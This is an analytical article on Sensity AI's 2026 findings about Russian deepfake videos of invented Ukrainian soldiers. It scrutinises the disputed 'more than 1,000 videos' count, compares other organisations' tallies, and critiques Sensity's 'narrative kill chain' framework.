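# Sensity AI's findings on Russian AI-generated videos in the war against Ukraine

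## What did Sensity AI and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation report?

In April 2026 Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, said that Russia had turned AI-made video into a large-scale tool of psychological war. It cited research by Sensity AI, a company that sells software for detecting such video. Sensity had found more than 1,000 videos on social media, including some in which invented Ukrainian soldiers despair, accuse their commanders of incompetence or call desertion their only way out of the war. Different videos address Ukrainian troops, Ukrainian civilians and the public in countries that support Ukraine. Sensity calls the pattern a "narrative kill chain", a sequence of messages that starts with a made-up speaker and leads towards the acceptance of surrender.

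### Sensity AI and the Center

Sensity was founded by Giorgio Patrini and Francesco Cavalli and has between 11 and 50 employees, according to the start-up directory Wellfound. The company dates from late 2018 and is based in the Netherlands, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sensity.ai* profile. DLD's conference biography *Giorgio Patrini* states that it was first called Deeptrace, an Amsterdam start-up that monitored and detected fake videos. Patrini, a machine-learning researcher, was its first chief executive and has worked at another company since March 2023, according to The Org's *Giorgio Patrini*. Cavalli is the founder who spoke to the press about the Ukraine research.

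Sensity's customers include defence and intelligence agencies, police forces and banks that check their clients' identities, according to the product directory CyberSecTools. The company therefore earns more when buyers take deepfakes seriously. An earlier Sensity report argued that firms selling identity checks based on selfies were underrating the danger. Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat* pointed out that Sensity was itself a vendor in that business and called the report's real-world implications unclear. The Ukraine research also has a sales side, as Sensity's web page on the findings, *Cognitive Warfare is Now Global, Digital, and Persistent*, advises intelligence analysts to screen every file automatically for signs of AI.

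The Center is part of the Ukrainian state. The National Security and Defense Council, which coordinates security policy under the president, decided to create it in March 2021. Under a presidential decree issued later that year, the Council's secretary directs the Center's work, and the president appoints and dismisses its head on the secretary's proposal, according to Kyiv Post's *Zelensky approves regulation on Center for Countering Disinformation*. The decree capped the staff at 52. Andriy Kovalenko, who had run the Center since January 2024, was its head at the time of the April announcement. He resigned on 28 September 2026, as Babel's *The head of the Center for Countering Disinformation Andriy Kovalenko is resigning* reports.

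The Center for Countering Disinformation's job is to identify and counter disinformation, propaganda and attempts to manipulate public opinion. *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025), an official account from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, reports that the Center had identified 21,335 "information threats" by May 2025. The account also describes work with Meta, Google and TikTok and with all of Ukraine's special services, including military intelligence.

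Sensity sells deepfake detectors, and the Ukrainian government, which publicised its finding, is at war with Russia. Both benefit if the threat looks large and well organised, which is a good reason to examine how Sensity counted and classified the videos, though it doesn't show whether the count is right. The two may also be less independent of each other than a company and a government office usually are, since Sensity says it worked on the report for a year "alongside the intelligence community inside and outside Ukraine", without naming any agency.

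### How the finding became public

Sensity probably published its report, *The Role of Deepfakes in Cognitive Warfare: A Case Study from the Ukraine Battlefront*, between 20 March and 9 April 2026. A 20 March copy of Sensity's reports page, in Longterm Wiki's *Sensity AI (Deepfake Detection Research)*, has a different report at the top; by 9 April the page listed the new one. Sensity offers the full text as a download on request, so most public accounts rely on the company's web summaries or the Center's interpretation of them.

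Euronews covered the research on 22 April in Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale*. The article describes several of the clips, quotes Cavalli, and reports a core dataset of 60 AI-manipulated videos alongside the more than 1,000 "similar" ones. Later coverage mostly omitted the figure of 60. The Center then posted its own statement on Telegram. Ukrinform, Ukraine's national news agency, relayed it in *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, and the Kyiv Post, an English-language newspaper, did the same in *Russia Turns AI Videos Into Mass Disinformation Weapon, Ukraine Says*. These two articles add little to the statement and do not independently confirm it.

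Descriptions of the finding became stronger as it spread. By May, an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, described a Russian "production system" with "three distinct assembly lines", one for each audience. It also credited Sensity with the view that Russia was largely achieving its aim of making real evidence open to dispute. Sensity's public summaries make more limited claims. They explain at length how the videos are meant to affect people and assert that such material wears people down over time, but they report no measurement of the videos' effect.

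Sensity AI's *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* makes three main claims about the videos. First, they are tailored to their audiences. Those for soldiers show encirclements and collapsing lines that never happened, or officers who insult recruits and lie about supplies, and are meant to cause exhaustion and doubt more than mutiny. Those for civilians, including Ukrainians abroad, are meant to weaken trust in the state and the army command. Those for Western viewers show exhausted or supposedly underage recruits to make further support look futile or morally doubtful. Second, the same few messages recur in many versions. Third, the videos don't need mass belief or a viral hit to work, only "repetition", "plausibility" and "psychological fatigue". Cavalli also told Euronews that "no single clip needs to go viral to be effective".

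The third claim is the most interesting and the hardest to test. If a clip can achieve its purpose even if few people watch it and nobody believes it, then low view counts and quick debunking don't count against the theory, and disproving it would require other evidence.

According to Ukrinform's account of the Center's statement, Russia's ultimate goal is "information chaos" in which anyone can dismiss any truth as a deepfake, so that Russia escapes responsibility for real crimes. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit wrongdoers gain when fakes are common enough that they can dismiss genuine footage as fake. Sensity's summaries mostly describe tired and doubtful audiences, whereas the Center was also thinking about evidence of war crimes. The two goals are compatible, but wearing audiences down would show up in morale and discrediting evidence in how people treat authentic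 video.

### The terms

*Synthetic video* is any video that AI has generated or altered, in whole or in part. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that makes a person, real or invented, appear to say or do something that never happened. The CJD Project's *Deepfakes as Digital Propaganda* (2024) traces the word to a Reddit user in 2017. It originally suggested a famous face on someone else's body, and many readers still understand it that way. That can mislead here because most of the people in the videos Sensity describes don't represent anyone in particular.

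There are two main ways to make such a person. A *face swap* replaces a person's face in existing footage with someone else's, so the body, the uniform and the trench may all be real. Euronews showed one example in which soldiers complain that they have heard nothing from their command. Another clip, of a tearful 23-year-old in uniform who says he does not want to die, was still circulating in Bulgaria in November 2026. The Bulgarian fact-checker Станимирова (2026) traced the face to a popular Russian streamer who supports the war, in *Това видео с украински войник, който плаче, е създадено с изкуствен интелект*. A TikTok account that no longer exists had spread the clip in 2025, along with similar ones using other Russian streamers' faces.

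The other way is to generate the whole scene with a *text-to-video model*, such as Sora 2 or Seedance. These models produce a clip from a written prompt or from reference material such as a photograph, so they don't need original footage. Either kind of video can have a synthetic voice, and Sensity found that synthetic voices delivered the key messages in the examples it examined. Some clips mix authentic footage with AI-made elements, which Euronews noted makes inconsistencies harder to spot.

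An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. A lone blogger who posts a video of a fake soldier for clicks is not running one, and neither is a government that broadcasts propaganda under its own name.

*Cognitive warfare* is the broadest of these terms, and both Sensity and the Center rely on it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the conflict daily, defines it in *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* as warfare that influences an opponent's reasoning, decisions and ultimately actions, to reach strategic goals with less fighting or none. The institute traces the Russian version to a Soviet idea called reflexive control, which the mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre described in 1967 as giving an opponent the grounds for their own decision. For example, if Western governments accept the premise that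 a Russian victory is inevitable, they may conclude on their own that aid to Ukraine is a waste.

The term "cognitive warfare" is too broad. The Institute for the Study of War's own examples include media, conferences, diplomacy, the seizure of a television tower in occupied Kherson, censorship inside Russia, and military action up to major combat. Nearly everything a state does in a war is meant to affect the enemy's decisions, so it is hard to name an act that the definition would exclude. The term also blurs who is acting, because it covers both Kremlin strategy and bloggers' own initiatives. The institute's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (September 2026) applied it to AI-altered footage of Russian territorial gains that never took place, while noting that making the footage appeared to be a "grassroots effort" in which several Russian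 military bloggers took part.

The institute reasonably replies that the term is broad on purpose. It holds that defenders who debunk one false story after another miss the premises those stories support, and a narrower term would encourage that habit. This may be good advice for governments, but calling a particular TikTok clip "cognitive warfare" presumes its purpose and leaves open who made it and whether it worked. The institute itself says that Russian information operations regularly fall short, fail or backfire.

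### Earlier deepfakes in the war

The first well-known case came on 16 March 2022, three weeks into the full-scale invasion. Pro-Russian hackers broke into a Ukrainian media website and uploaded a video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to say that he had resigned and fled Kyiv, and told his troops to lay down their arms. Hackers also put the message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24. According to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine*, a survey of cases up to April 2024, the video was so crude that few could miss the forgery. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels soon called it a fake too, but boasted that it had persuaded some Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. *Deepfakes in warfare*, an article by Irish researchers in The Conversation, reports that most Ukrainians knew the announcement was false.

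Those researchers, at the Lero centre in University College Cork, had just published a study of nearly 5,000 tweets from the first seven months of 2022. Lero's *First ever study of wartime deepfakes reveals their impact on news media* also mentions a deepfake of Vladimir Putin announcing peace with Ukraine, so not all deepfakes of presidents served the Russian side.

Later videos targeted commanders and officials. In November 2023, pro-Kremlin sources made three videos in which General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, seemed to blame Zelensky for an aide's death and predict his own death. The gestures and facial expressions were awkward, but DFRLab judged the videos clearly more advanced than the Zelensky fake. After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, the Russian channel NTV broadcast a supposed interview in which Oleksii Danilov, a former secretary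 of the National Security and Defense Council, seemed to gloat about the attack. Its makers had joined two real interviews and added an AI-generated voice.

Two other cases in the same survey look more like what Sensity later described. In one, hackers used doctored footage of former president Petro Poroshenko on a Zoom call with members of Ukraine's International Legion, to draw them into agreeing with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. They blamed the flaws in the picture on a bad connection. The fake only had to convince a handful of people for the length of a call. The other case, like the videos Sensity later described, featured unknown men presented as soldiers with a grievance against Kyiv. They claimed to belong to the 117th Territorial Defense Brigade and appealed to Zaluzhnyi to remove the government. The brigade replied that they had never served in it, and the Center suggested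 that the makers had used deepfake technology.

DFRLab concluded in 2024 that none of this had fooled a broad audience, and that old methods, such as real footage with a false caption or actors in Ukrainian uniform, worked at least as well. In 2025, videos of anonymous invented soldiers became common. That November, the Center identified a batch of TikTok videos that falsely showed Ukrainian troops surrendering en masse near Pokrovsk. The OECD lists the episode in its register of AI incidents as *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025). Other videos used invented civilians. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading new series of AI videos imitating “street interviews with Ukrainians”* describes passers-by who all say, in almost the same words, that they want peace at any cost.

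A video of an invented soldier is harder to refute than a fake video of a president. Zelensky can go on camera and deny that he surrendered, but nobody can issue a denial on behalf of a man who does not exist, and viewers have no real face or voice to compare him with. A brigade can check its rolls only if the video names it. Deepfakes of real public figures still circulate as well. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels shared deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to research by the monitoring company NewsGuard that gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) reported.

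## What does the figure of more than 1,000 videos count?

The public record leaves at least three ways to read the figure. Depending on which is right, Sensity could have confirmed 60 fakes or more than 1,000. Sensity's web summaries don't contain the figure, and the Euronews article and the Center's statement word it differently.

### The two wordings

Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien write for Euronews that Sensity found "more than 1,000 similar videos" on social media and identified "a core dataset of 60 videos manipulated by artificial intelligence". Just before this, they describe two clips, one in which a soldier films a trench lined with dead and wounded men and another in which a soldier says he doesn't want to serve with his commanders. "Similar" could mean that the more than 1,000 videos are also AI-made, or only that they show the same kind of scene. Real Ukrainian soldiers also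 film themselves in trenches, and the article points out that the fakes exploit this authentic footage.

According to the Center's statement, as Ukrinform relayed it, "more than 1,000 synthetic videos" form part of the narrative kill chain. The statement doesn't include the figure of 60, and it adds to the Euronews version the claims that all of the videos are synthetic and that they all belong to one system. The Center may have good grounds for both claims, since it might have read the full report, and Sensity did its research alongside intelligence agencies inside Ukraine. But someone shortening the Euronews sentence could have arrived at the same wording by accident.

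Cavalli's remark to Euronews about "thousands of synthetic videos targeting smaller audiences" seems to support the Center's version. But he was contrasting the present with the old fear of one fake video of a president, so he was probably describing the general situation, not his company's dataset.

Neither of the two web pages that Sensity AI drew from the report explains how the company searched for videos or decided which ones were fake. The closest they come to data is a matrix that sets the steps of the kill chain against the three audiences. Sensity says the matrix "empirically demonstrates" that the categories of video are not randomly distributed. The strength of that evidence depends on how many videos the matrix includes. The pages name at least six steps, so it has at least 18 cells. With 18 cells and each video in a single cell, 60 videos would average about three per cell, and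 1,000 would average about 55. A very strong pattern could still show up with three videos per cell, but a moderate one could easily be chance.

### Three readings

On the Center's reading, Sensity confirmed more than 1,000 fakes and chose 60 for close study. "Core dataset" would be a natural name for such a selection, and a company that sells automatic detection could easily run a thousand clips through its own software. If the videos appeared over a year, that is nearly three a day, which wouldn't take a large organisation. The German broadcaster DW found that a single TikTok account, since deleted, had posted dozens of clips of soldiers crying in military vehicles. A few dozen accounts as active as that one would produce a thousand videos.

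Alternatively, Sensity may have collected more than 1,000 suspicious videos and confirmed 60 as fake. This fits the Euronews wording best, because the article applies the phrase "manipulated by artificial intelligence" only to the 60. It also fits Sensity's description of the investigation in its summary on cognitive warfare, which says that intelligence analysts use automatic screening to sort through large datasets faster. If the period was a year, the confirmed fakes would average little more than one a week. The remaining 940 or so videos could include real soldiers' complaints, clips with actors, and fakes that Sensity could not confirm. Sensity did not necessarily test these videos and find them authentic, so the figures would not show that only 6% of such videos are fake.

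The last possibility is that Sensity found 60 original videos and more than 1,000 copies or versions of them, a modest 17 or so for each original. Euronews describes clips that start on TikTok or Telegram and then move to X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Posting each of the 60 videos once on all six platforms would produce 360 posts. Sensity also says that deepfakes can be repackaged, translated and given new voices, so a single invented soldier might appear in several languages. If this reading is right, a small number of people could have made everything Sensity found, and the figure of 1,000 mostly measures how widely their videos spread.

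More than one reading may be partly right, since some of the thousand may be copies, some separate fakes and some genuine. The Euronews wording deserves more weight than the Center's because it is more specific and comes from reporters who quoted Sensity's founder. A writer summarising the findings could easily leave out the number 60 but is unlikely to have invented it. The public evidence shows at most that Sensity identified 60 videos as AI-manipulated and found more than 1,000 that resemble them, an unknown share of which are also synthetic.

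Even if Sensity confirmed fewer than a thousand fakes, it seems likely from the other counts below that well over a thousand are in circulation.

The number of videos is also a poor guide to how many people saw them. Most of the clips on the TikTok account that DW examined had only a few thousand views, but two had over 800,000, one over 1.5 million and one over 2.1 million. Together, those four drew at least 5.2 million views. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that a clip from May 2026 drew over 915,000 views on Facebook. In it, an invented soldier asks whether his sacrifice is necessary while politicians build "a third house on the French Riviera". For comparison, the Ukrainian outlet Texty found a network of 629 TikTok accounts that attacked mobilisation and the army. The Facebook clip drew nearly as many views as false stories about draft offices, which drew about 920,000 according to The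 Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026).

### What a reader would need to know

To interpret Sensity's count, a reader would need at least the following:

- The period. Sensity's web summaries don't give the dates of the videos. A thousand videos in a year is about three a day, and a thousand in three months is eleven.
- The platforms, and how much of each one Sensity could search. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), found 88% of the instances in its own data for 2025 on X. It puts this down partly to the presence of fake accounts there and partly to easier access to X's data, since most large platforms restrict it. Many of Sensity's videos started on TikTok or Telegram, so its total may depend heavily on what researchers can see there.
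- The search method. Keywords, lists of known pro-Russian accounts and tips from intelligence agencies would each turn up a different thousand videos.
- The rule for deciding which videos belong to the campaign. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes channels that used AI scripts, voices and news anchors to mix real war news with invented events. They showed signs of coordination, but they were farming views. A search for synthetic war videos would find them, and a count of Russian psychological operations should probably leave them out.
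- The treatment of reposts, new edits and translations. This alone could account for the whole gap between 60 and 1,000.
- The threshold for calling a clip synthetic. A real trench scene with a synthetic voice might or might not qualify. If software made the decision, its error rate matters too.

### How the claim grew

Coverage dropped the figure of 60 almost immediately. A day after the Euronews article, the news digest *April 23, 2026* (Rosalie, 2026) credited "Ukrainian officials and researchers at Sensity" with identifying over 1,000 synthetic videos. This made the officials look like a second source, although the Center had cited Sensity's findings. The digest also described a shift towards "industrialized, pipeline-driven influence operations". The Kyiv Post kept the Center's wording but described the kill chain as "structured" and reported that Ukrainian officials saw a coordinated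 campaign.

The Cipher Brief's essay in May went furthest, describing a "production system" and three assembly lines. It argued that the Russian effort "isn't a campaign", because a campaign has an end and identifiable decision-makers who can choose to stop it. A count of clips found on social media can't establish any of this. A thousand videos by hundreds of unconnected people would give the same total as a thousand from one office in Moscow. To show that a production system exists, researchers would need evidence about the makers, such as shared accounts, payments, scripts or working files.

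Sensity calls synthetic media in this war a "programmable and repeatable component of hybrid warfare", which gives the essay some support because it suggests organised production. But the same summary says that platform mechanics drive the spread of the videos more than central coordination does, and that the same content can reach soldiers, civilians and foreign audiences simultaneously. In Sensity's account, one set of narratives is adapted to three audiences that partly share the same feeds, which is a less elaborate arrangement than three separate production lines.

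The total stayed at "more than 1,000" from one account to the next, but the description of the videos changed from "similar" to all synthetic, then to parts of a system, and finally to the output of a factory.

### Other counts

Several organisations count AI-made propaganda, and each uses its own unit. In early 2025 the Center reported 191 Russian "information operations" with AI-generated content so far that year, with at least 84.5 million views, according to Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare*. That averages about 440,000 views per operation. The Center's examples include face swaps, real footage with a synthetic voice, and still images of soldiers or their families, so 191 is not a count of videos. Some of these images are used to collect viewers' personal data, so some of the material may have been closer to fraud than to propaganda.

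The EEAS counts "incidents", which it defines as actions by one or more actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive. It found 540 in 2025, and Ukraine was a target in 112 of them. AI was involved in 147 of the 540, up from 41 in 2024. The EEAS recorded about 43,000 pieces of content across all the incidents, or roughly 80 per incident, so the 147 could easily contain more items than the 1,000-plus videos Sensity counted. Many of those items would be text, though, because the EEAS includes AI writing, translation and automated distribution as well as video. It attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the rest unattributed but noted signs that they were coordinated with Russian or Chinese networks. It also warns that its data are a selective sample, so some of the rise from 41 to 147 could reflect where its analysts looked.

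The Center also publicised the EU figures. Kohanets reported the 540 cases, citing the Center, in *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows*. A reader who saw only the headline could mistake the number for a Ukrainian count of Russian AI operations, but about a quarter of the cases involved AI, and the EU had attributed fewer than a third to Russia.

Sensity's count is separate from a similar one by Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, which tracks state-run influence campaigns. According to The Ukrainian Week, Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for a Russian disinformation network called Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026. AI Uniti's *State of Narrative Attack* (July 2026), a vendor's report, also credits Microsoft with that figure. The two counts are easily confused because both concern Russian AI video and circulated in the first half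 of 2026, but neither confirms the other. Microsoft's covers one network in one quarter, and that network specialises in supposed whistle-blowers and fake news reports rather than weeping soldiers. Some videos may appear in both totals, but the matching number is a coincidence.

It is also unclear what Microsoft's figure counts. Bloomberg counted just over 190 fabricated stories from Storm-1516 since August 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). New ones appeared almost daily in late March and early April 2026. Even at one story a day for the whole quarter, a thousand videos would mean about eleven per story. Microsoft may have counted copies and translations, or it may have included many videos that Bloomberg did not treat as stories.

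Reports have already confused stories with videos. Meduza reports that more than 40% of the network's stories target Ukraine and another third concern elections abroad. The Ukrainian Week gives nearly the same proportions for the narratives in Microsoft's videos. Most likely, a statistic about Bloomberg's 190 stories was applied to Microsoft's 1,000 videos.

The choice of unit can greatly change a count. NewsGuard (2026) found that Storm-1516 had published 34 false claims about France and Germany since January 2025. Those claims appeared in 175,000 posts and articles, more than 5,000 times the number of claims, and drew 274 million views on X.

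| Who counted | Unit | Count | Period and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensity, in Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien | "Similar" videos; videos manipulated by AI | More than 1,000; 60 | Period not stated; mainly invented or altered Ukrainian soldiers |
| The Center, in Ukrinform | Information operations with AI content | 191, with at least 84.5 million views | Early 2025; Russian operations |
| EEAS | Incidents | 540, of which 147 involved AI | 2025; worldwide |
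| Microsoft, in The Ukrainian Week | AI-generated videos | More than 1,000 | First quarter of 2026; Storm-1516 only |
| Bloomberg, in Meduza | Fabricated stories | More than 190 | August 2023 to April 2026; Storm-1516 only |
| NewsGuard | False claims; posts and articles | 34; 175,000 | January 2025 to February 2026; Storm-1516 on France and Germany |

Adding these counts together would produce a meaningless total because the same video can appear in several of them. Suppose someone released a video of an invented soldier in February 2025 and others reposted it in 20 versions. It could count as one of the Center's 191 operations, part of one EU incident, one of Sensity's 60 videos and 20 of its more than 1,000, so the total would include the same fake 23 times.

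Comparing counts over time is also unreliable, even when they come from the same organisation. In July 2025 Microsoft identified more than 200 "instances" of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, more than double the number a year earlier, according to AP's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US*. Microsoft's figure for Storm-1516 in early 2026 averages over 330 videos a month from one Russian network. An "instance" could contain many videos, so the two figures don't show that AI propaganda grew that fast, though it may well have.

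## How does the "narrative kill chain" work?

The narrative kill chain is Sensity AI's way of sorting the videos by message. The company's web summary lists six steps without numbering them, but it keeps the same order for every audience and calls the last two "later stages", so the intended sequence is fairly clear.

Sensity mentions a possible seventh element, "symbolic victory narratives", only in its passage on Western audiences. These narratives suggest that the war's outcome is already settled, so viewers can stop paying attention. Sensity probably means a type of video rather than another step in the chain.

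### The six steps

Sensity matches few clips to the steps in its web summaries, but clips that journalists and fact-checkers have examined show what each step could look like.

1. Manufactured identity is the invention of a speaker whom viewers are inclined to trust, usually a soldier or an ordinary civilian. Sensity holds that a convincing manner, often including Ukrainian speech or dialect, matters more here than factual detail. The tearful conscript with a Russian streamer's face opens with "I've been mobilized, I'm heading to Chasiv Yar", according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, has noticed the same technique and calls such characters "synthetic authoritative figures", as Euromaidan Press reports.
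2. Emotional grievance makes the viewer feel sorry for the speaker, or angry on his behalf. The conscript goes on: "Help me, I don't want to die." Other invented soldiers complain of shortages of food and equipment, as Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Warns AI Fake "Soldier Videos" Flood Social Media*. In a clip described in Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads deepfake claiming Ukraine 'mobilizes' men with mental disorders*, voices off camera mock a recruit who seems mentally ill.
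3. Command delegitimization directs the anger at officers and the government. "I don't want to serve with them," a soldier says of the military leadership in a clip that Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe. In other videos, according to Sensity, officers admit to sending "cannon fodder" to the front. The Center has also debunked a story that Ukrainian soldiers had orders to kill comrades who tried to retreat or surrender, as RBC-Ukraine reports.
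4. Situational hopelessness is the message that the battle or the war is lost whatever anyone does. For soldiers this means encirclements and collapsing lines. For civilians it is slower and more political: nothing improves, no institution listens and the demands for sacrifice never end.
5. Normalization of surrender or compliance presents giving up as sensible and humane. Sensity describes "guided surrender videos" that offer soldiers a "psychological exit option". The fake mass surrenders near Pokrovsk are a cruder version, in which giving up looks normal because so many men are doing it.
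6. Cynical meaning destruction is the only step that Sensity's summary leaves without any description. It associates the later stages with "overt nihilism", so the message is presumably that the sacrifice has no point and no cause deserves it. The invented soldier who asks why he should sacrifice himself while politicians build houses on the Riviera comes close, though he would fit under command delegitimization too.

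### One clip, step by step

On 12 November 2025, a Ukrainian-language Facebook page posted a video of soldiers standing on a battlefield with their hands raised. One says four short sentences in Ukrainian. Myth Detector's *An AI-generated Video Claims That Ukrainian Military Commanders Have Fled* quotes him and explains why the clip is synthetic.

The clip clearly uses a manufactured identity. The men look like Ukrainian soldiers and the speaker uses Ukrainian, but he gives no name or unit that anyone could check. "The command has fled" is an example of command delegitimization, "There is no communication" and "There is no ammunition" of situational hopelessness, and "We were deceived" of emotional grievance. The raised hands normalize surrender, though no one mentions it. Nothing in the clip clearly amounts to cynical meaning destruction, because the speaker's sense of betrayal assumes that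 his commanders owed him something.

Five of the six steps therefore fit into one short clip, and the speech goes through steps three, four and two in that order. Another analyst could reasonably code the clip differently, because missing ammunition is also a complaint about the command, and the people who deceived the speaker are most likely his commanders. Putting all four sentences under command delegitimization would leave only three steps: a false identity, an attack on the command and a surrender. These coding choices matter because Sensity's case for deliberate targeting depends on which steps it finds emphasized for which audience.

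### How the mix changes by audience

Sensity's written account of the three audiences gives the following picture.

| Step | Ukrainian troops | Ukrainian public and diaspora | Western publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured identity | Not singled out | Emphasized | Emphasized |
| Emotional grievance | Emphasized | Emphasized | Emphasized |
| Command delegitimization | Emphasized | Emphasized | Present, to make Ukraine look like a failing state |
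| Situational hopelessness | Emphasized | Builds up over time as political fatigue | Emphasized |
| Normalization of surrender or compliance | Emphasized | Used sparingly | Not mentioned |
| Cynical meaning destruction | Not singled out | Used sparingly | Not mentioned |
| Intended result | Fatigue and doubt | Distrust of the state, less civic participation | A sense that support is futile or morally doubtful |

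The kill chain is most complete when it targets troops. In Sensity's theory, a soldier who has watched several invented encirclements starts to anticipate threats that don't exist, which adds to the mental load of an already extreme situation. Doubt about officers then makes soldiers a little less sure of every order. The surrender message makes most sense for troops because they are the ones who can surrender.

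The videos aimed at civilians dwell on distress and fear for children and shift the blame from Russia to Ukrainian incompetence. Sensity thinks their makers hold back on the last two steps because open nihilism could provoke a backlash. The videos already succeed if they make civilians stop volunteering and lose patience with mobilization.

Western viewers aren't in danger themselves, so their support depends on whether the war seems just and winnable. A clip of a suffering recruit shocks them but contains no information about the wider battle. They can then see withdrawal as, in Sensity's words, "an act of prudence rather than betrayal".

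Oddly, the chain's final step, cynical meaning destruction, reaches hardly anyone in Sensity's account. Sensity doesn't emphasize it for any of the three audiences, and mentions it only to say that civilians rarely get it. Troops may get some of it, since Sensity says they receive the chain "most fully".

Sensity AI and the Center use the word "modular" differently. Sensity AI calls the videos modular because people can alter and repost them. For example, someone could keep the picture of a weeping soldier but replace a line about food with one about cowardly officers, which would change the clip's theme from emotional grievance to command delegitimization. The Center calls the whole system modular, meaning that different audiences get different sets of messages. In both senses the parts work separately, which doesn't quite fit the image of a chain.

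The Center's summary, as Ukrinform relayed it, also differs from Sensity's web text on several points. The Center lists discrediting Ukrainian refugees among the aims of the videos for Western audiences, whereas Sensity's text mentions Ukrainians abroad only as viewers, in the same group as civilians at home. The Center also reports that videos for civilians encourage "acceptance of Russian conditions", but Sensity lists compliance among the messages that civilians seldom get. The Kyiv Post instead writes "normalize Russian-imposed conditions", which could refer to life under occupation as well as to peace terms.

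The Center may have found these points in the full report or added them from its own monitoring. There are AI-made street interviews in which supposed passers-by want peace at any cost, so its description of the propaganda could be right even if it didn't come from Sensity.

Sensity's last step also differs from the "information chaos" that the Center calls Russia's ultimate goal. Judging by its name, the step concerns meaning rather than whether people trust footage. A soldier could believe every video he sees is real and still decide that the war isn't worth his life.

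### Where the idea comes from

The US military uses the term "kill chain" for the steps of an attack: find a target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage the target and assess the result. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process.

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written by three employees of the arms company Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer break-ins, which it divided into seven phases. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), hides malicious code in a file such as a PDF (weaponization) and sends it, for example by email (delivery). The code runs (exploitation), installs a way back in (installation) and contacts the attacker's server (command and control). Only then can the attacker steal or damage data (actions on objectives).

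This order comes from the way computers work, since nobody can install a backdoor on a machine before their code has run there. Hutchins and colleagues could therefore promise that "just one mitigation breaks the chain". If a filter stops the email, the attack fails, even if the code inside exploits an unknown flaw. Their paper also includes a matrix, which sets the seven phases against defensive actions such as detecting, denying or disrupting the attack. An empty cell shows where a defence is missing. Sensity's matrix sets steps against audiences instead, so it describes whom the videos are for but doesn't cover defences.

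In *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain* (2019), the security technologist Bruce Schneier applied the idea to propaganda. His model was Operation Infektion, the 1980s campaign that spread the rumour that the United States had created HIV. His eight steps are to find divisions in a society, seed alternative stories, wrap them in some truth, build an audience, hide the source, cultivate people who will repeat the stories, deny everything and play a long game. He acknowledged that the comparison with computer security was imperfect. The steps overlap, propagandists can take them out of order, and no single defence is enough. *Influence Operations Kill Chain*, the revised version he published that August, calls influence operations "elusive to define" and adds that "we know it when we see it".

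*Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media*, an article in the Journal of Information Warfare, also starts from the computer model but defines each stage by what an operation is meant to get its audience to do. This makes it closer to Sensity's approach than Schneier's list is, since his list describes what propagandists do.

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a chain of ten links based on the abuses that Meta's security teams deal with, from espionage to scams. Ben Nimmo investigates influence operations, and Eric Hutchins was first author on the Lockheed Martin paper. Their chain starts before reconnaissance because even a propagandist needs an internet connection, an email address and some accounts. In one of their hypothetical cases, an operation registers fake accounts through an unusual email provider, gives them AI-generated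 profile pictures and then spams links to state media. Investigators who spot that combination of provider and picture could remove further accounts before they post anything.

Nimmo and Hutchins set two rules that are directly relevant to Sensity's framework. They include only behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and they exclude anything that can "only be hypothesized, such as an operation's strategic goal". They also call their links modular, meaning that not every operation goes through every phase.

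Sensity wasn't the first company to apply the kill chain to narratives. Blackbird.AI, which sells a similar product for detecting what it calls narrative attacks, had a seven-stage model by 2021 and has used the name "Narrative Kill Chain" for a webinar about it. According to Patterson's *Narrative Kill Chain*, the model then grew into a catalogue of tactics under headings such as targeting, framing and amplification. The company's chief executive, Wasim Khaled, explained that narrative attacks run on many platforms at once, whereas break-ins proceed in sequence.

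Most of these models describe what an attacker does, but Sensity's steps, apart from the first, describe what the messages mean and how they are meant to affect people. Investigators can't observe the destruction of a viewer's sense of meaning the way they can observe someone registering an account.

### Is it really a chain?

Some steps could still work if another were removed, though the name "kill chain" implies that removing one would stop the rest. Sensity doesn't make that claim in its web summaries. Even if no video could turn anyone against Ukraine's generals, a Western viewer could still see weeping recruits and collapsing lines and conclude that aid was a waste. A soldier who trusted his commanders could still believe that his position was hopeless. By Sensity's own account, the mix skips steps for some audiences, which an intruder in a computer network couldn't do.

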